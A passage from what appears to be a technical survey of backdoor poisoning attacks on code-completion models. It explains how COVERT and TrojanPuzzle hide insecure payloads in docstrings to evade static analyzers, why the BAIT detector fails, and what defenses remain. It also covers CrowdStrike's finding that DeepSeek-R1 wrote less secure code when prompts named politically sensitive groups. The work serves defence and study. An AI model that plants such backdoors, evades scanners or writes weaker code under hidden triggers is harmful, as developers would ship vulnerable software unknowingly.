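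So the tester only needs to guess the first token, which means about 50,000 candidates instead of 10⁴⁷. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of clean prompts. A short warm-up stage discards tokens whose continuations vary too much between prompts. A second stage extends the remaining candidates into full sequences and gives each a Q-score, the average probability of its tokens. For a sequence t₁ … tₙ, the Q-score averages P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) over the positions after the first and over all the clean prompts x. A Q-score near 1 means the model continues the same way whatever the prompt, and BAIT reports the model as backdoored. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar regularity in backdoored language models, called "sequence lock".

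This method fails on code for two reasons. First, the same vulnerability can be written in many ways. The Flask payload opens a template file whose name depends on the page the developer is building, so it might be `order.html` after one prompt and `unsubscribe.html` after another. The structure and the flaw stay the same, but the tokens differ. Suppose a payload has ten tokens after the first, and the model gives eight of them a probability of 0.98 and the other two, a filename and a variable name, a probability of 0.1 each. The Q-score is then about 0.80. Yan and colleagues tested BAIT with a cutoff of 0.85, chosen to suit it as well as possible, so this payload would go undetected. Second, harmless lines after the payload can also lower the score. In one case BAIT recovered a complete payload, but the Q-score was only 0.72.

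The opposite problem is that harmless code can get a high Q-score because it is often highly repetitive. If the tester appends `month`, the model will very likely list January, February, March and so on after every prompt, giving a Q-score close to 1 even though the output is harmless. In another case, BAIT started from the correct first token of a payload that disables certificate checks, but instead produced the long, standard text that a program uses to identify itself as a web browser, with a Q-score of 0.90.

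Yan and colleagues measured both problems on three families of code models with about 7 billion parameters each: CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. They poisoned 84 models with one of three vulnerabilities. These were the unescaped Flask template, a web request that doesn't check the server's certificate, and a server that accepts connections on all of a computer's network interfaces. They began by giving BAIT the correct first token, which a real defender would have to find:

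| Vulnerability | Poisoned models | Correct payload | Wrong code | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unescaped template | 30 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| No certificate check | 30 | 46.7% | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| All network interfaces | 24 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

"No result" means that BAIT stopped during the warm-up because the continuations varied too much. This happened most often with the template payload. With the network payload, BAIT always completed the warm-up but recovered the wrong code half the time, mainly because the model wrote the first line of the payload and then commented out the rest.

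In a full scan, BAIT has to find the first token as well. Yan and colleagues allowed six hours per model and counted a detection as correct only if BAIT also recovered the right vulnerability. Their precision and recall figures imply that BAIT correctly detected 8 of the 84 poisoned models. For the template vulnerability, BAIT flagged all 30 models but recovered the real payload in only 4.

BAIT also flagged clean models, with a false-positive rate of 100% for the template vulnerability, 100% for certificate checks and 11% for network interfaces, an average of 70%. If anything, the time limit helped BAIT, since a longer scan would have tried more tokens and been more likely to come across harmless boilerplate. The cutoff had looked reasonable when BAIT started from the correct token, because every Q-score above 0.9 then belonged to a real payload, but a scan of the whole vocabulary has many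 more chances to produce a high score by accident.

When Yan and colleagues had another language model check each of BAIT's high-scoring sequences for the vulnerability in question, the false-positive rate fell to zero. But this version detected only 30% of the models with the template payload and 17% of those with each of the other two payloads, because the check can't recover a payload that BAIT missed. Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of completions instead of their exact tokens.

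### Where label-based defenses still fit

The older methods can still be useful for software security because some code models are classifiers. A defect detector, for example, classifies a function as "vulnerable" or "safe". An attacker who wants it to miss certain flaws can add a trigger to vulnerable functions and label them "safe". The poisoned functions are then mislabeled, and a defense has only two labels to test.

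Researchers continue to develop these defenses for tasks with labels. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) applies activation clustering to code models, on the premise that clean and poisoned inputs get the same prediction for different reasons. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) computes spectral signatures for code models one label at a time, and reports that existing attacks reached a 100% success rate at a 1% poisoning rate. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still computes the signatures class by class. Trigger inversion has also progressed on language models with classes to test. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li et al., 2025) reports reliable recovery of trigger phrases, using clean samples from a suspected target class.

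This also matters for coding assistants because a company may use a trained defect detector to screen training files or completions. If an attacker has poisoned the detector, it will pass the code it is meant to catch. The company can run activation clustering or spectral signatures on the detector's training data, where each function has a label that can be wrong.

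## COVERT and TrojanPuzzle: insecure code hidden in docstrings

A static analyzer can screen training files without labels. It can catch SIMPLE, the plain attack from Schuster and colleagues, because the payload is part of the poisoned file's working code. Aghakhani and colleagues used SIMPLE as their baseline and designed two more attacks, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, which evade the Semgrep rule for the Flask payload by putting the insecure code in docstrings.

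### Why analyzers skip docstrings and models learn from them

A docstring is text between triple quotation marks that explains what a piece of Python code does. Python treats it as a string and never executes it. Here is the same line twice, first as code and then inside triple quotation marks:

```python
page = jinja2.Template(source).render(name=name)

"""
page = jinja2.Template(source).render(name=name)
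"""
```

A static analyzer typically first parses the file into a tree of statements, calls and values. The first copy becomes a call to `render` on a template, which the Semgrep rule matches. The second becomes a single string with the same characters but no call, so the rule doesn't match. This is sensible for a tool that looks for vulnerabilities, since a string that nobody executes can't expose a website to an attack, and warnings about it would waste developers' time.

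A language model is trained without such a tree and learns to predict every token in the file, inside quotation marks or outside them. If a docstring contains a Flask function up to the point where it renders a page, followed by the payload, training on it makes the payload more likely after similar code. When a developer later writes a similar function as real code, most of the preceding tokens are the same, so the model may suggest the payload there too.

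COVERT relies on this transfer. It puts the entire poisoned file in a docstring, including the harmless code around the payload. According to Aghakhani and colleagues, a docstring containing only the payload would teach the model to suggest that payload inside docstrings, where it does no harm.

A defender can catch COVERT with a plain text search, which covers docstrings as well as code. A search for `jinja2.Template` followed by `.render` finds the payload in either place. The defender has to know what to search for, but a list of well-known insecure calls would include many likely payloads.

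### TrojanPuzzle leaves a word out

TrojanPuzzle defeats that search by never including the complete payload in the training data. In the Flask version, the missing part is the word `render`. The model has to get it from the developer's own file, and it usually can, because most Flask files that render a page import the `render_template` function near the top.

Language models are good at copying words from earlier in a prompt, and the poisoned files teach the model to do so here. Each file has several copies. In each copy, a random word replaces `render` in the import line, and the same word replaces it in the payload:

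| File | Word in the import line | Word in the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned copy 1 | Home | Home |
| Poisoned copy 2 | All | All |
| Poisoned copy 3 | family | family |
| Developer's file | render | render, if the model follows the pattern |

The model learns to copy the word from one place to the other, because only the match between them stays constant and memorising any one of these words wouldn't help it predict the next copy. Given a real Flask file, the model copies `render` from the import line and produces a working payload that appears nowhere in the poisoned data.

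The rest of the payload is still there, and Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who knows the payload could search for that. How well this works depends on what is left. They tested four types of weakness:

| Weakness | Secure code | Payload | Missing part | Relevant files with the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | `render_template()` | `jinja2.Template().render()` | `render` | 98.1% |
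| Path traversal (CWE-22) | `send_from_directory()` | `send_file()` | `send` | 87.5% |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | `yaml.safe_load()` | `yaml.load()` with the default loader | `aml` | 91.9% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | `%s` | `'%s'` | the quotation marks | 37.3% |

The first row leaves `jinja2.Template`, which is rare enough to search for. The last leaves `%s`, which is also in the secure version of the query. (The odd fragment `aml` is one of the two tokens that make up `yaml`.)

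YAML is a format for configuration files, and `safe_load` accepts only basic kinds of data from it. The default loader accepts every kind, which can let an attacker who supplies the file run commands. In the SQL payload, `%s` marks where a database driver will insert a visitor's text. The driver puts quotation marks around that text, so if the programmer adds another pair, the two pairs cancel out and the database treats the text as part of the command. In Aghakhani and colleagues' example, a visitor unsubscribing from a mailing list could delete the whole list.

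### The cost of the missing word

The model can copy the missing part only if the developer's prompt contains it. The final column of the table shows how often ordinary files of the relevant kind contained it. This requirement hardly limits the attack for three of the weaknesses, but most of the SQL files had no single quotation marks to copy.

Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which published the paper in 2024, objected that TrojanPuzzle doesn't work for arbitrary vulnerabilities. They had asked for an example of improper input validation (CWE-20), but Aghakhani and colleagues couldn't provide one. The team accepted that the attack has this limitation, but said they lacked this particular example because they used only code from real repositories and found none with a suitable context.

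The model can also make mistakes when copying. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (not the 2026 study that tested BAIT), repeated the attacks with other payloads. One payload made a server accept connections on all network interfaces, and the missing part was the address `'0.0.0.0'`, including its quotation marks. The poisoned model tended to leave out the quotation marks, which made the code invalid Python. Only 1.9% of its suggestions contained a working payload, or 21.3% counting the broken ones.

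The restriction helps the attacker by making the backdoor less likely to activate without its trigger. In the first version of their paper, Aghakhani and colleagues used an added comment containing the missing word as the trigger, and they also tested prompts without the comment. After three passes over the training data, the path traversal payload appeared in 17.75% of completions for the prompts without the comment with SIMPLE, 8.5% with COVERT and 0.75% with TrojanPuzzle. A tester using ordinary prompts would therefore have had much more trouble noticing TrojanPuzzle. The published version of the paper uses trigger contexts instead of the added comment.

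### Success rates

The experiments used CodeGen, a family of open code models from Salesforce, in sizes of 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, both very small by current standards. In the main setting, the researchers fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. These were ten files with 16 copies each. TrojanPuzzle needs the copies so that it can vary the random word between them, and SIMPLE and COVERT received identical copies to keep the comparison fair. The researchers tested each weakness with 40 prompts.

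This table gives attack@10 for the small model, averaged over the four weaknesses:

| Attack | Average over three passes | After the third pass |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 41.9% | 36.9% |
| COVERT | 41.3% | 36.3% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 16.9% |

On average, moving the poison into docstrings barely lowered the attack's success rate, while leaving out a word halved it. The reviewers considered TrojanPuzzle's rate low enough to limit its practical use, and Aghakhani and colleagues agreed that it could. All three rates overstate the risk to a developer who sees one suggestion at a time.

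Success rates also differed widely between payloads, which the averages don't show. For path traversal, attack@10 after two passes was 72.5% for SIMPLE, 77.5% for COVERT and 52.5% for TrojanPuzzle. The Flask payload was the hardest for all three attacks. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to its rarity in ordinary code, which meant the base model had been trained on few examples of it before the poisoning.

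The experiments by Yan, Wang and colleagues fit that explanation. They used the same small model and the same share of poison, but with an added comment as the trigger. The figures below are the share of 40 prompts for which at least one of ten completions contained a working payload, averaged over three passes:

| Payload | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unescaped template | 54.2% | 22.5% | 28.3% |
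| No certificate check | 75.0% | 73.3% | 84.2% |
| All network interfaces | 74.2% | 65.8% | 14.2% |

COVERT succeeded nearly as often as SIMPLE on the certificate payload, but less than half as often on the Flask payload, which is much rarer in ordinary code. The first version of the TrojanPuzzle paper reported an even wider gap for Flask, with SIMPLE succeeding on 14 of 40 prompts after three passes, TrojanPuzzle on two and COVERT on none. Hiding a payload in docstrings therefore seems to work well mainly when the model has already partly learned that payload.

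General quality tests did not reveal the poisoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. After one pass of fine-tuning, it was 4.21 for a model trained without poison and between 4.15 and 4.23 for the poisoned models.

Longer training weakened the attacks, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that image classifiers fit poisoned data more closely as training continues. When they extended the path traversal experiment to ten passes, attack@10 fell to 45% for SIMPLE, 50% for COVERT and 17.5% for TrojanPuzzle. These rates are still far too high for extra training to count as a defense, and training beyond the second pass brought no general improvement.

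### More clean data and larger models

A defender might hope that a larger training set would dilute the poison. Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the set to 160,000 files and kept the same 160 poisoned ones, which halved the poisoned share to 0.1%. The success rates barely changed. In the first version of the paper, the path traversal payload appeared for these numbers of prompts out of 40, after three passes and with ten completions each:

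| Attack | 0.2% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 20 | 19 |
| COVERT | 18 | 19 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 19 | 21 |

Their explanation is that large language models can memorise rare training examples. Adding clean files doesn't change how often the model processes each poisoned file during a pass, and few of the clean files deal with the trigger context. This is consistent with the later finding that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples as a dataset grows.

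Dilution sometimes helps, though. Yan, Wang and colleagues ran the same test with three rewritten versions of the Flask payload, placed in working code. For two of them, halving the poison's share of the data reduced the number of insecure suggestions by about a third. The third version produced about as many as before, so adding clean data is a poor substitute for finding the poison.

A larger model was not more resistant to the attacks. In the first version's path traversal test, after two passes, the 2.7-billion-parameter model suggested the payload for 55% of prompts under SIMPLE, 47.5% under COVERT and 40% under TrojanPuzzle. The small model's figures were 40%, 30% and 27.5%. The pattern was less clear after one pass, when TrojanPuzzle did better on the large model and COVERT slightly worse. TrojanPuzzle works only if the model can learn a pattern and apply it to a new word, so more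 capable models probably aren't immune.

### Stripping comments

COVERT and TrojanPuzzle keep all their insecure code in docstrings, so a trainer can stop both attacks by deleting docstrings and comments before training. Yan, Wang and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that such text may not be essential for fine-tuning a completion model.

However, comments and docstrings account for about 22% of the characters, not counting spaces, in the Python files used to train StarCoder, an open code model, according to *Code Needs Comments* (Song, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Removing them shrank the set from 20.8 billion tokens to 16.7 billion. The paper also reports that the density of comments in training data significantly affects how well a model performs on programming tasks. This is plausible because a model can learn from comments how English descriptions correspond to code.

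Other studies suggest that the effect of removing comments depends on the task. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) reports that, for models translating between C++, Java and Python, keeping comments in the training data improved three of the six translation directions and made no significant difference to the others. Comments are commonly removed for bug fixing, but *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi, 2026) reports that models were up to three times as accurate when both the training data and the prompts had comments. But another language model had written those comments by looking at the corrected code, so they were unusually helpful and described what the buggy code should have done. When the prompts had no comments, training with them made little difference.

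A model trained on stripped files would presumably also write fewer comments. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) reports that preventing models from writing comments in their answers lowered some models' scores by up to 14.5% and raised the scores of others.

Stripping all comments and docstrings therefore seems likely to hurt a general assistant, which has to follow instructions in English. It may do less harm when a company fine-tunes an existing model to complete its own code, since the base model has already learned from commented files. Fine-tuning is also when these attacks add their poison.

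A more selective filter could keep most of the benefit. The trainer could parse the text inside each docstring as Python and run the usual security rules on it. This should catch COVERT, because its docstrings contain whole files of valid code. It wouldn't reliably catch TrojanPuzzle, since a rule that matches calls to `render` won't match a call to `Home`. The trainer could go further and drop any docstring that is a complete program. This would also remove some harmless text, because ordinary comments sometimes contain source code, as *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models* (2022) notes. But it would keep the English explanations, which are probably the most useful for training.

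### Removing near-duplicates

The 16 copies of each poisoned file are another weakness. For SIMPLE and COVERT the copies were identical, so a trainer who removed exact duplicates after collecting the data would have cut the poison from 160 files to ten. Aghakhani and colleagues removed duplicates only from the ordinary code, before they added the poison, so their success rates don't carry over to a trainer who removes duplicates after collecting the data.

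An attacker using SIMPLE or COVERT could avoid the problem by starting from 160 different files, which Aghakhani and colleagues say might even work better. TrojanPuzzle depends more on repetition. Its copies differ only in the random word, so a filter for near-duplicates should find many of them. The researchers reply that an attacker could add random comment lines to make the copies less alike, but this wouldn't help if the trainer ignored comments when comparing files.

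Unlike stripping comments, this check has almost no downside. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter near-duplicate filter to a training set that had already been filtered for near-duplicates. The stricter filter reduced the Python portion from 75.6 GB to 62.0 GB, and the resulting models did slightly better. Trainers therefore have good reason to use such a filter even if they aren't worried about poisoning.

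### Scanning the output

Yan, Wang and colleagues' second objection is harder to answer. A docstring can hide the payload in the training data, but the attack succeeds only if the model suggests the payload as working code, which a scanner can check. The Semgrep rule that found every SIMPLE file will also match the finished suggestions from COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, since the model has by then filled in TrojanPuzzle's missing word. In Yan, Wang and colleagues' experiments, static analyzers or GPT-4 could detect all the insecure suggestions from these three attacks. Their own attack, CodeBreaker, rewrites the payload to avoid such scans.

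Aghakhani and colleagues left output scanning out of their evaluation because a payload that only promotes one company's libraries would pass any security scan. They argued that defenders therefore need ways to deal with the poisoning itself.

The argument is sound for that kind of payload, but it does little to support the case for COVERT and TrojanPuzzle. An attacker who wants to promote a library could use SIMPLE and has no reason to hide the code in a docstring, because an analyzer that scans the training data would let it through anyway. Hiding the payload is useful only when an analyzer would recognise it, and the same analyzer can then recognise it in the model's output. All four payloads in the paper's experiments are ones an analyzer would recognise. The conclusion of the paper's first version comes close to making the same point, since it lists testing the model's suggestions before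 they reach programmers as one possible response.

The remaining threat depends on whether anyone scans the code the assistant suggests. COVERT would work well against a company that checks its training data carefully but lets its developers accept suggestions unchecked. The scanner also needs a suitable rule for each weakness. A rule for direct calls to Jinja won't detect an extra pair of quotation marks in a database query.

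Even with a reliable scanner, a defender can't tell whether the model is poisoned, because a clean model can suggest insecure code too. Before any poisoning, the small CodeGen model suggested the vulnerable SQL query at least once in fifty tries for 10% of the test prompts.

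## How common insecure code is in ordinary repositories

In ordinary repositories, programmers make the same mistakes that attackers use as payloads. A defender who searches training files for these mistakes will find many that no attacker planted. Some of the matches will be harmless, because the same line of code can be safe in one program and dangerous in another.

### The same line, safe and unsafe

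Security scanners commonly flag all four of these lines:

```python
hashlib.md5(data).hexdigest()
yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.Loader)
requests.get(url, verify=False)
server.bind(("0.0.0.0", 8080))
```

The first computes an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of some data. MD5 is good enough for detecting accidental damage to a downloaded file, which a program can do by comparing the file's fingerprint with the expected one. But MD5 is a poor way to store passwords, because it is so quick to compute that a thief can test enormous numbers of guesses.

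Bandit's *B324* rule rates MD5 as a high-severity problem and suggests adding `usedforsecurity=False` if the hash has no security purpose. That argument only records the programmer's intent, which the scanner cannot confirm. Code Pathfinder's *MD5 Used for Password Hashing* describes a rule that infers the purpose from nearby names such as `passwd` or `credential`, so the rule would probably miss a password in a variable called `value`.

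The YAML line uses the unsafe default loader, which is harmless if the program wrote the file itself but dangerous if a stranger uploaded it. Bandit's *B506* rule flags the call either way, and its own example is the harmless case, in which the program loads text it has just produced. PyYAML's developers had always documented the danger and offered `safe_load` as an alternative. When someone registered the behaviour as a vulnerability in 2017, the developers thought they could not feasibly make `safe_load` the default, because it handles only part of the YAML format and many programs relied on the rest.

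The third line uses the Requests library to fetch a web page without checking the server's certificate, so an attacker on the network can impersonate the server. *Advanced Usage*, part of the Requests documentation, notes that skipping the check may be useful in local development or testing. CodeQL's *Request without certificate validation* recommends never skipping it. The stricter advice makes sense for a scanner, which can't determine whether a file will stay on the developer's laptop or end up in a live product.

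The last line makes a server accept connections on all of a computer's network interfaces. Bandit's *B104* rule looks only for the text `0.0.0.0`. But many programs run in a container, an isolated environment with its own private network. Code Pathfinder's *Socket Bound to All Interfaces (0.0.0.0)* explains that outsiders can then reach only the ports that the container publishes. Those ports are usually set in a separate configuration file, so the Python file alone doesn't show whether outsiders can reach the server.

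Whether a use is safe depends on what the hash is for, who supplied the YAML file, and where the program will run. Some analyzers can trace data from an upload form to the line that loads it, but only if they have the whole program. A scanner that receives training files one at a time can often do no better than flag every use.

### Counts in 18,310 repositories

Aghakhani and colleagues counted how often three of their four payloads appeared in the repositories they had collected, which held 614,901 Python files after deduplication. The Flask payload, a direct call to Jinja, appeared seven times, unsafe YAML loading 87 times, and `send_file`, the path traversal payload, 504 times. Not all 504 are vulnerabilities, because `send_file` is harmless when users can't control which file it sends.

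The secure alternatives follow a different order. In 40% of the repositories, Aghakhani and colleagues found `render_template` in 1,345 files, `safe_load` in 862 and `send_from_directory` in 88. Scaling these up to the full collection gives this rough comparison:

| Weakness | Payload (occurrences) | Secure alternative (estimated files) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 7 | 3,400 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 87 | 2,200 |
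| Path traversal | 504 | 220 |

For path traversal, the payload was more common than the safe call. This may explain why the clean CodeGen model suggested `send_file` for some prompts but never suggested the other two payloads in the table.

The attacks worked best with the two more common payloads, `send_file` and unsafe YAML loading, which fits Aghakhani and colleagues' explanation that the Flask payload was hard to teach because it is rare. Three payloads are too few to prove this, especially since they also differ in length and complexity. Still, an attacker has reason to prefer a common mistake, which seems easier to teach and attracts less attention.

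### Insecure code in training sets

Insecure code was common well before coding assistants. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele et al., 2013) analysed 11,748 apps that used cryptography and found at least one mistake in 88% of them. Encrypting in ECB mode was one of the mistakes it checked for.

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) looked for insecure code in training data by running Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public dataset drawn from GitHub. Bandit flagged 6,965 of them, or about 6%, for problems such as MD5, hard-coded passwords and web requests without a timeout. The researchers had expected 10% to 15%. They couldn't check the results by hand, so the 6% includes some false positives, and it leaves out anything Bandit has no rule for.

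The rate for whole files is probably higher, because a file usually contains several functions. If each function had an independent 6.1% chance of a warning, 27% of files with five functions would have at least one. Careless code tends to cluster in the same files, which would lower that figure.

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, used a much narrower measure. They looked for files in The Stack v2, a large public dataset for training code models, that someone had later changed to fix a CVE. (Unlike a CWE, a CVE is a numbered public record of one vulnerability in one product.) The most heavily deduplicated version of the dataset has 87.2 million files. Of these, 19,944 had a newer version whose change note mentioned a CVE, and the notes covered 6,947 different CVEs.

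That is about one file in 4,400, or 0.02%. The method misses every flaw that nobody reported or whose fix didn't mention the CVE number. It can also count harmless files that a programmer changed along with the fix. Most of these vulnerabilities should be real, but we can infer little from the total about how many others there are.

Many of the fixes had been available for years. Half of the updates that Jahanshahi and Mockus found, including ordinary bug fixes and new features, dated from before about June 2020, and the dataset came out in 2024. A trainer could replace many known vulnerable files with their corrected versions, but this wouldn't remove a poisoned file that nobody had corrected.

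### What a flagged file tells a defender

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned, as in the main TrojanPuzzle experiments. If its scanner flags every poisoned file and 5% of the 79,840 unpoisoned ones, it flags 4,152 files, of which only 3.9% are poisoned. The other 3,992 are false alarms in a search for poisoning, but many may contain real flaws.

In general, with P poisoned files, C clean files and a false-alarm rate of f, the poisoned share of the flagged files is P / (P + fC), provided the scanner catches all the poison. The result depends heavily on f:

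| Clean files flagged | False alarms | Poisoned share of flagged files | Data lost by discarding them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 798 | 16.7% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 3,992 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 7,984 | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| 27% | 21,557 | 0.7% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 39,920 | 0.4% | 50.1% |

The 27% row uses the estimate for files with five functions. The 10% and 50% rows are for a language model used as the scanner. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on finding vulnerable functions, and each wrongly flagged between 10% and 50% of the safe ones.

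A smaller model built for security did better, wrongly flagging 9.7% of safe functions. About nine in ten of its warnings were correct (90.4% precision), but with that false-alarm rate, this is possible only if nearly half or more of the functions in the test were vulnerable. At the same false-alarm rate on the 80,000 files, at most 2% of its warnings would be for poisoned files.

These low percentages matter less if the company discards every flagged file. In the 5% case, it would lose 5.2% of its data and remove all of the poison, without having to tell poisoned files from other flagged files. But scanners mostly flag code that handles passwords, databases and web requests, so the company would lose a larger share of its examples of these tasks, where good examples matter most.

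There is little direct evidence on how much insecure training code harms a model. Xia and Alalfi trained one model on all their functions and another on only those that passed Bandit, then gave each model five security-related tasks. The second model wrote a safer database query, and its code was no less correct overall. Both models mostly produced code that didn't work, so the comparison is weak evidence about useful assistants.

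Discarding the flagged files also doesn't show the company whether anyone attacked it. A clean dataset in which the scanner flagged 5.2% of files would produce the same total. The rate could easily vary by that much between ordinary datasets, and the company can't know what its own rate would have been without poison.

Counting each kind of warning separately can reveal more. Going by Aghakhani and colleagues' counts, 79,840 clean files should contain about one direct call to Jinja, 11 unsafe YAML loads and 65 uses of `send_file`. If an attacker added 160 files with one of these payloads, the poison would make up about 99% of the matches for Jinja, 94% for YAML or 71% for `send_file`. A company with a similar, trusted dataset for comparison would easily notice a jump from one match to 161, though the jump might have an innocent cause, such as a popular tutorial that many people copied. The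 jump would be less noticeable for a mistake as common as using MD5.

None of this helps with poison that the scanner can't recognise, such as the docstrings in COVERT and TrojanPuzzle. If the scanner missed all 160 files but flagged 5% of the clean ones, discarding the flagged files would raise the poisoned share of the data from 0.20% to 0.21%.

### The same amount of poison in more data

The search gets harder as datasets grow, because false alarms increase with the size of the dataset while the amount of poison an attacker needs may not. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides the best evidence for the second point. A team led by Alexandra Souly of the UK AI Security Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is usual. The poisoned documents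 taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed roughly as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

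Producing gibberish is much simpler than writing a vulnerability in the right context, so 250 may not be the right number for insecure code. The closest evidence for code comes from Aghakhani and colleagues, who also tried the path traversal attack with a dataset of 240,000 files, of which the 160 poisoned files made up only 0.067%. The success rates did not change significantly.

Suppose that 250 poisoned files are hidden in a dataset the size of the deduplicated Stack v2. A scanner that flags 5% of clean files would raise almost 4.4 million false alarms, or about 17,400 for each poisoned file. At one minute per file, one person would need about 36 years of full-time work to check them. Checking the 4,152 flagged files in the fine-tuning example would take less than two weeks, though a reviewer would still struggle to distinguish a planted mistake from an accidental one. Discarding every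 flagged file would remove about 5% of the data at either scale.

### How often clean models write vulnerable code

A defender who tests the finished model has a similar problem, because clean models also write vulnerable code. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) tested GitHub Copilot on security-relevant tasks and found about 40% of its programs vulnerable.

Newer models do better on security, but not reliably. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven companies on 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task involved a security-relevant operation, but the prompt didn't mention security. The researchers collected 100 answers per task from each model and ran every program against ordinary tests and an attack.

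The newest flagship models in the study, all from 2026, wrote working but insecure code in 13% to 28% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. Google's newer models wrote both secure code and working code far more often than its older ones, so the share of answers that worked but were insecure hardly changed.

Other studies report different rates, partly because they use different tasks and scoring methods. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven mostly older models on 500 prompts each and reports vulnerabilities in 48.4% to 62.4% of their outputs, with a rate of 87% for integer arithmetic. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that more than 13% of the code from frontier models was vulnerable even when the prompt asked for security and included a static analyzer's guidelines.

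The overall rate of vulnerable code is therefore a poor test for poisoning. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code for 13% of prompts, and an attacker makes it always do so in a context that accounts for 1% of prompts. The overall rate rises only to 13.9%, an increase much smaller than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Rates for a single weakness would show a much larger change, but they also vary widely between models. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested several weaknesses that poisoning researchers have used as payloads. For cross-site scripting, the share of working answers that were insecure had reached zero for OpenAI's flagship, so a sudden increase there would be suspicious, while the share for Alibaba's Qwen models stayed at the maximum. For path traversal, at least half of the working answers were insecure in each of the newest models except the OpenAI and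 DeepSeek flagships.

Comparing a model with its predecessor can also be misleading, because upgrades sometimes make security worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro brought back a weakness that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated, in which a program runs a user's text as code. In several families, newer models asked to search a text chose a more sophisticated solution that introduced another flaw. They treated the user's search term as a regular expression (a pattern for matching text), which lets an attacker write a pattern that takes so long to process that it ties up the server. The older models avoided this by using a plain text search.

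### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek-R1

Even a phrase that reliably makes a model's code less secure isn't proof of poisoning. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found such an effect in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the model on 50 coding tasks while varying one sentence in its instructions, which might say that the code was for a financial institution or for an organisation based in Taiwan. With 121 versions of the sentence and five attempts at each task, this produced 30,250 responses. Another language model then judged how secure the code was. On 85 responses that a person had also scored, it was 91% accurate at judging whether the code was vulnerable.

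With nothing added to the instructions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its responses. The rate was 27.2% when the instructions described an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. None of these details was relevant to the tasks. The researchers ran the model's published weights directly, so a filter in DeepSeek's app can't explain the results.

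The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. Each version of the sentence received 250 responses, so a rate of 27.2% means 68 of them were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. A difference that large would arise by chance roughly 3% of the time if the responses were independent. Among 120 comparisons, a few such differences are likely even if the wording has no effect. But chance is less likely to explain why several of the affected phrases concerned subjects politically sensitive in China.

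If the effect is real, it looks like a trigger, but CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which could then have affected its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike offers this account only as a possible explanation because it had no access to DeepSeek's training process.

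The variety of mistakes also fits a general drop in quality better than an ordinary poisoning attack. The attacks on coding assistants described so far each teach the model one specific payload, so the same flaw should keep appearing. CrowdStrike's examples included hard-coded passwords and keys, weak password storage, an administrator page open to anyone, and invalid PHP code.

A recurring flaw in a model's code doesn't prove that someone poisoned the model. In tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, DeepSeek's V4 models used unsafe deserialization in almost every working answer to the relevant tasks, with no trigger in the prompt. Newer models from Z.ai and MiniMax also did worse on these tasks than earlier ones, though the decline was less severe. Common coding habits are therefore a more likely cause than poisoning.

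## CodeBreaker: vulnerabilities rewritten to pass security scanners

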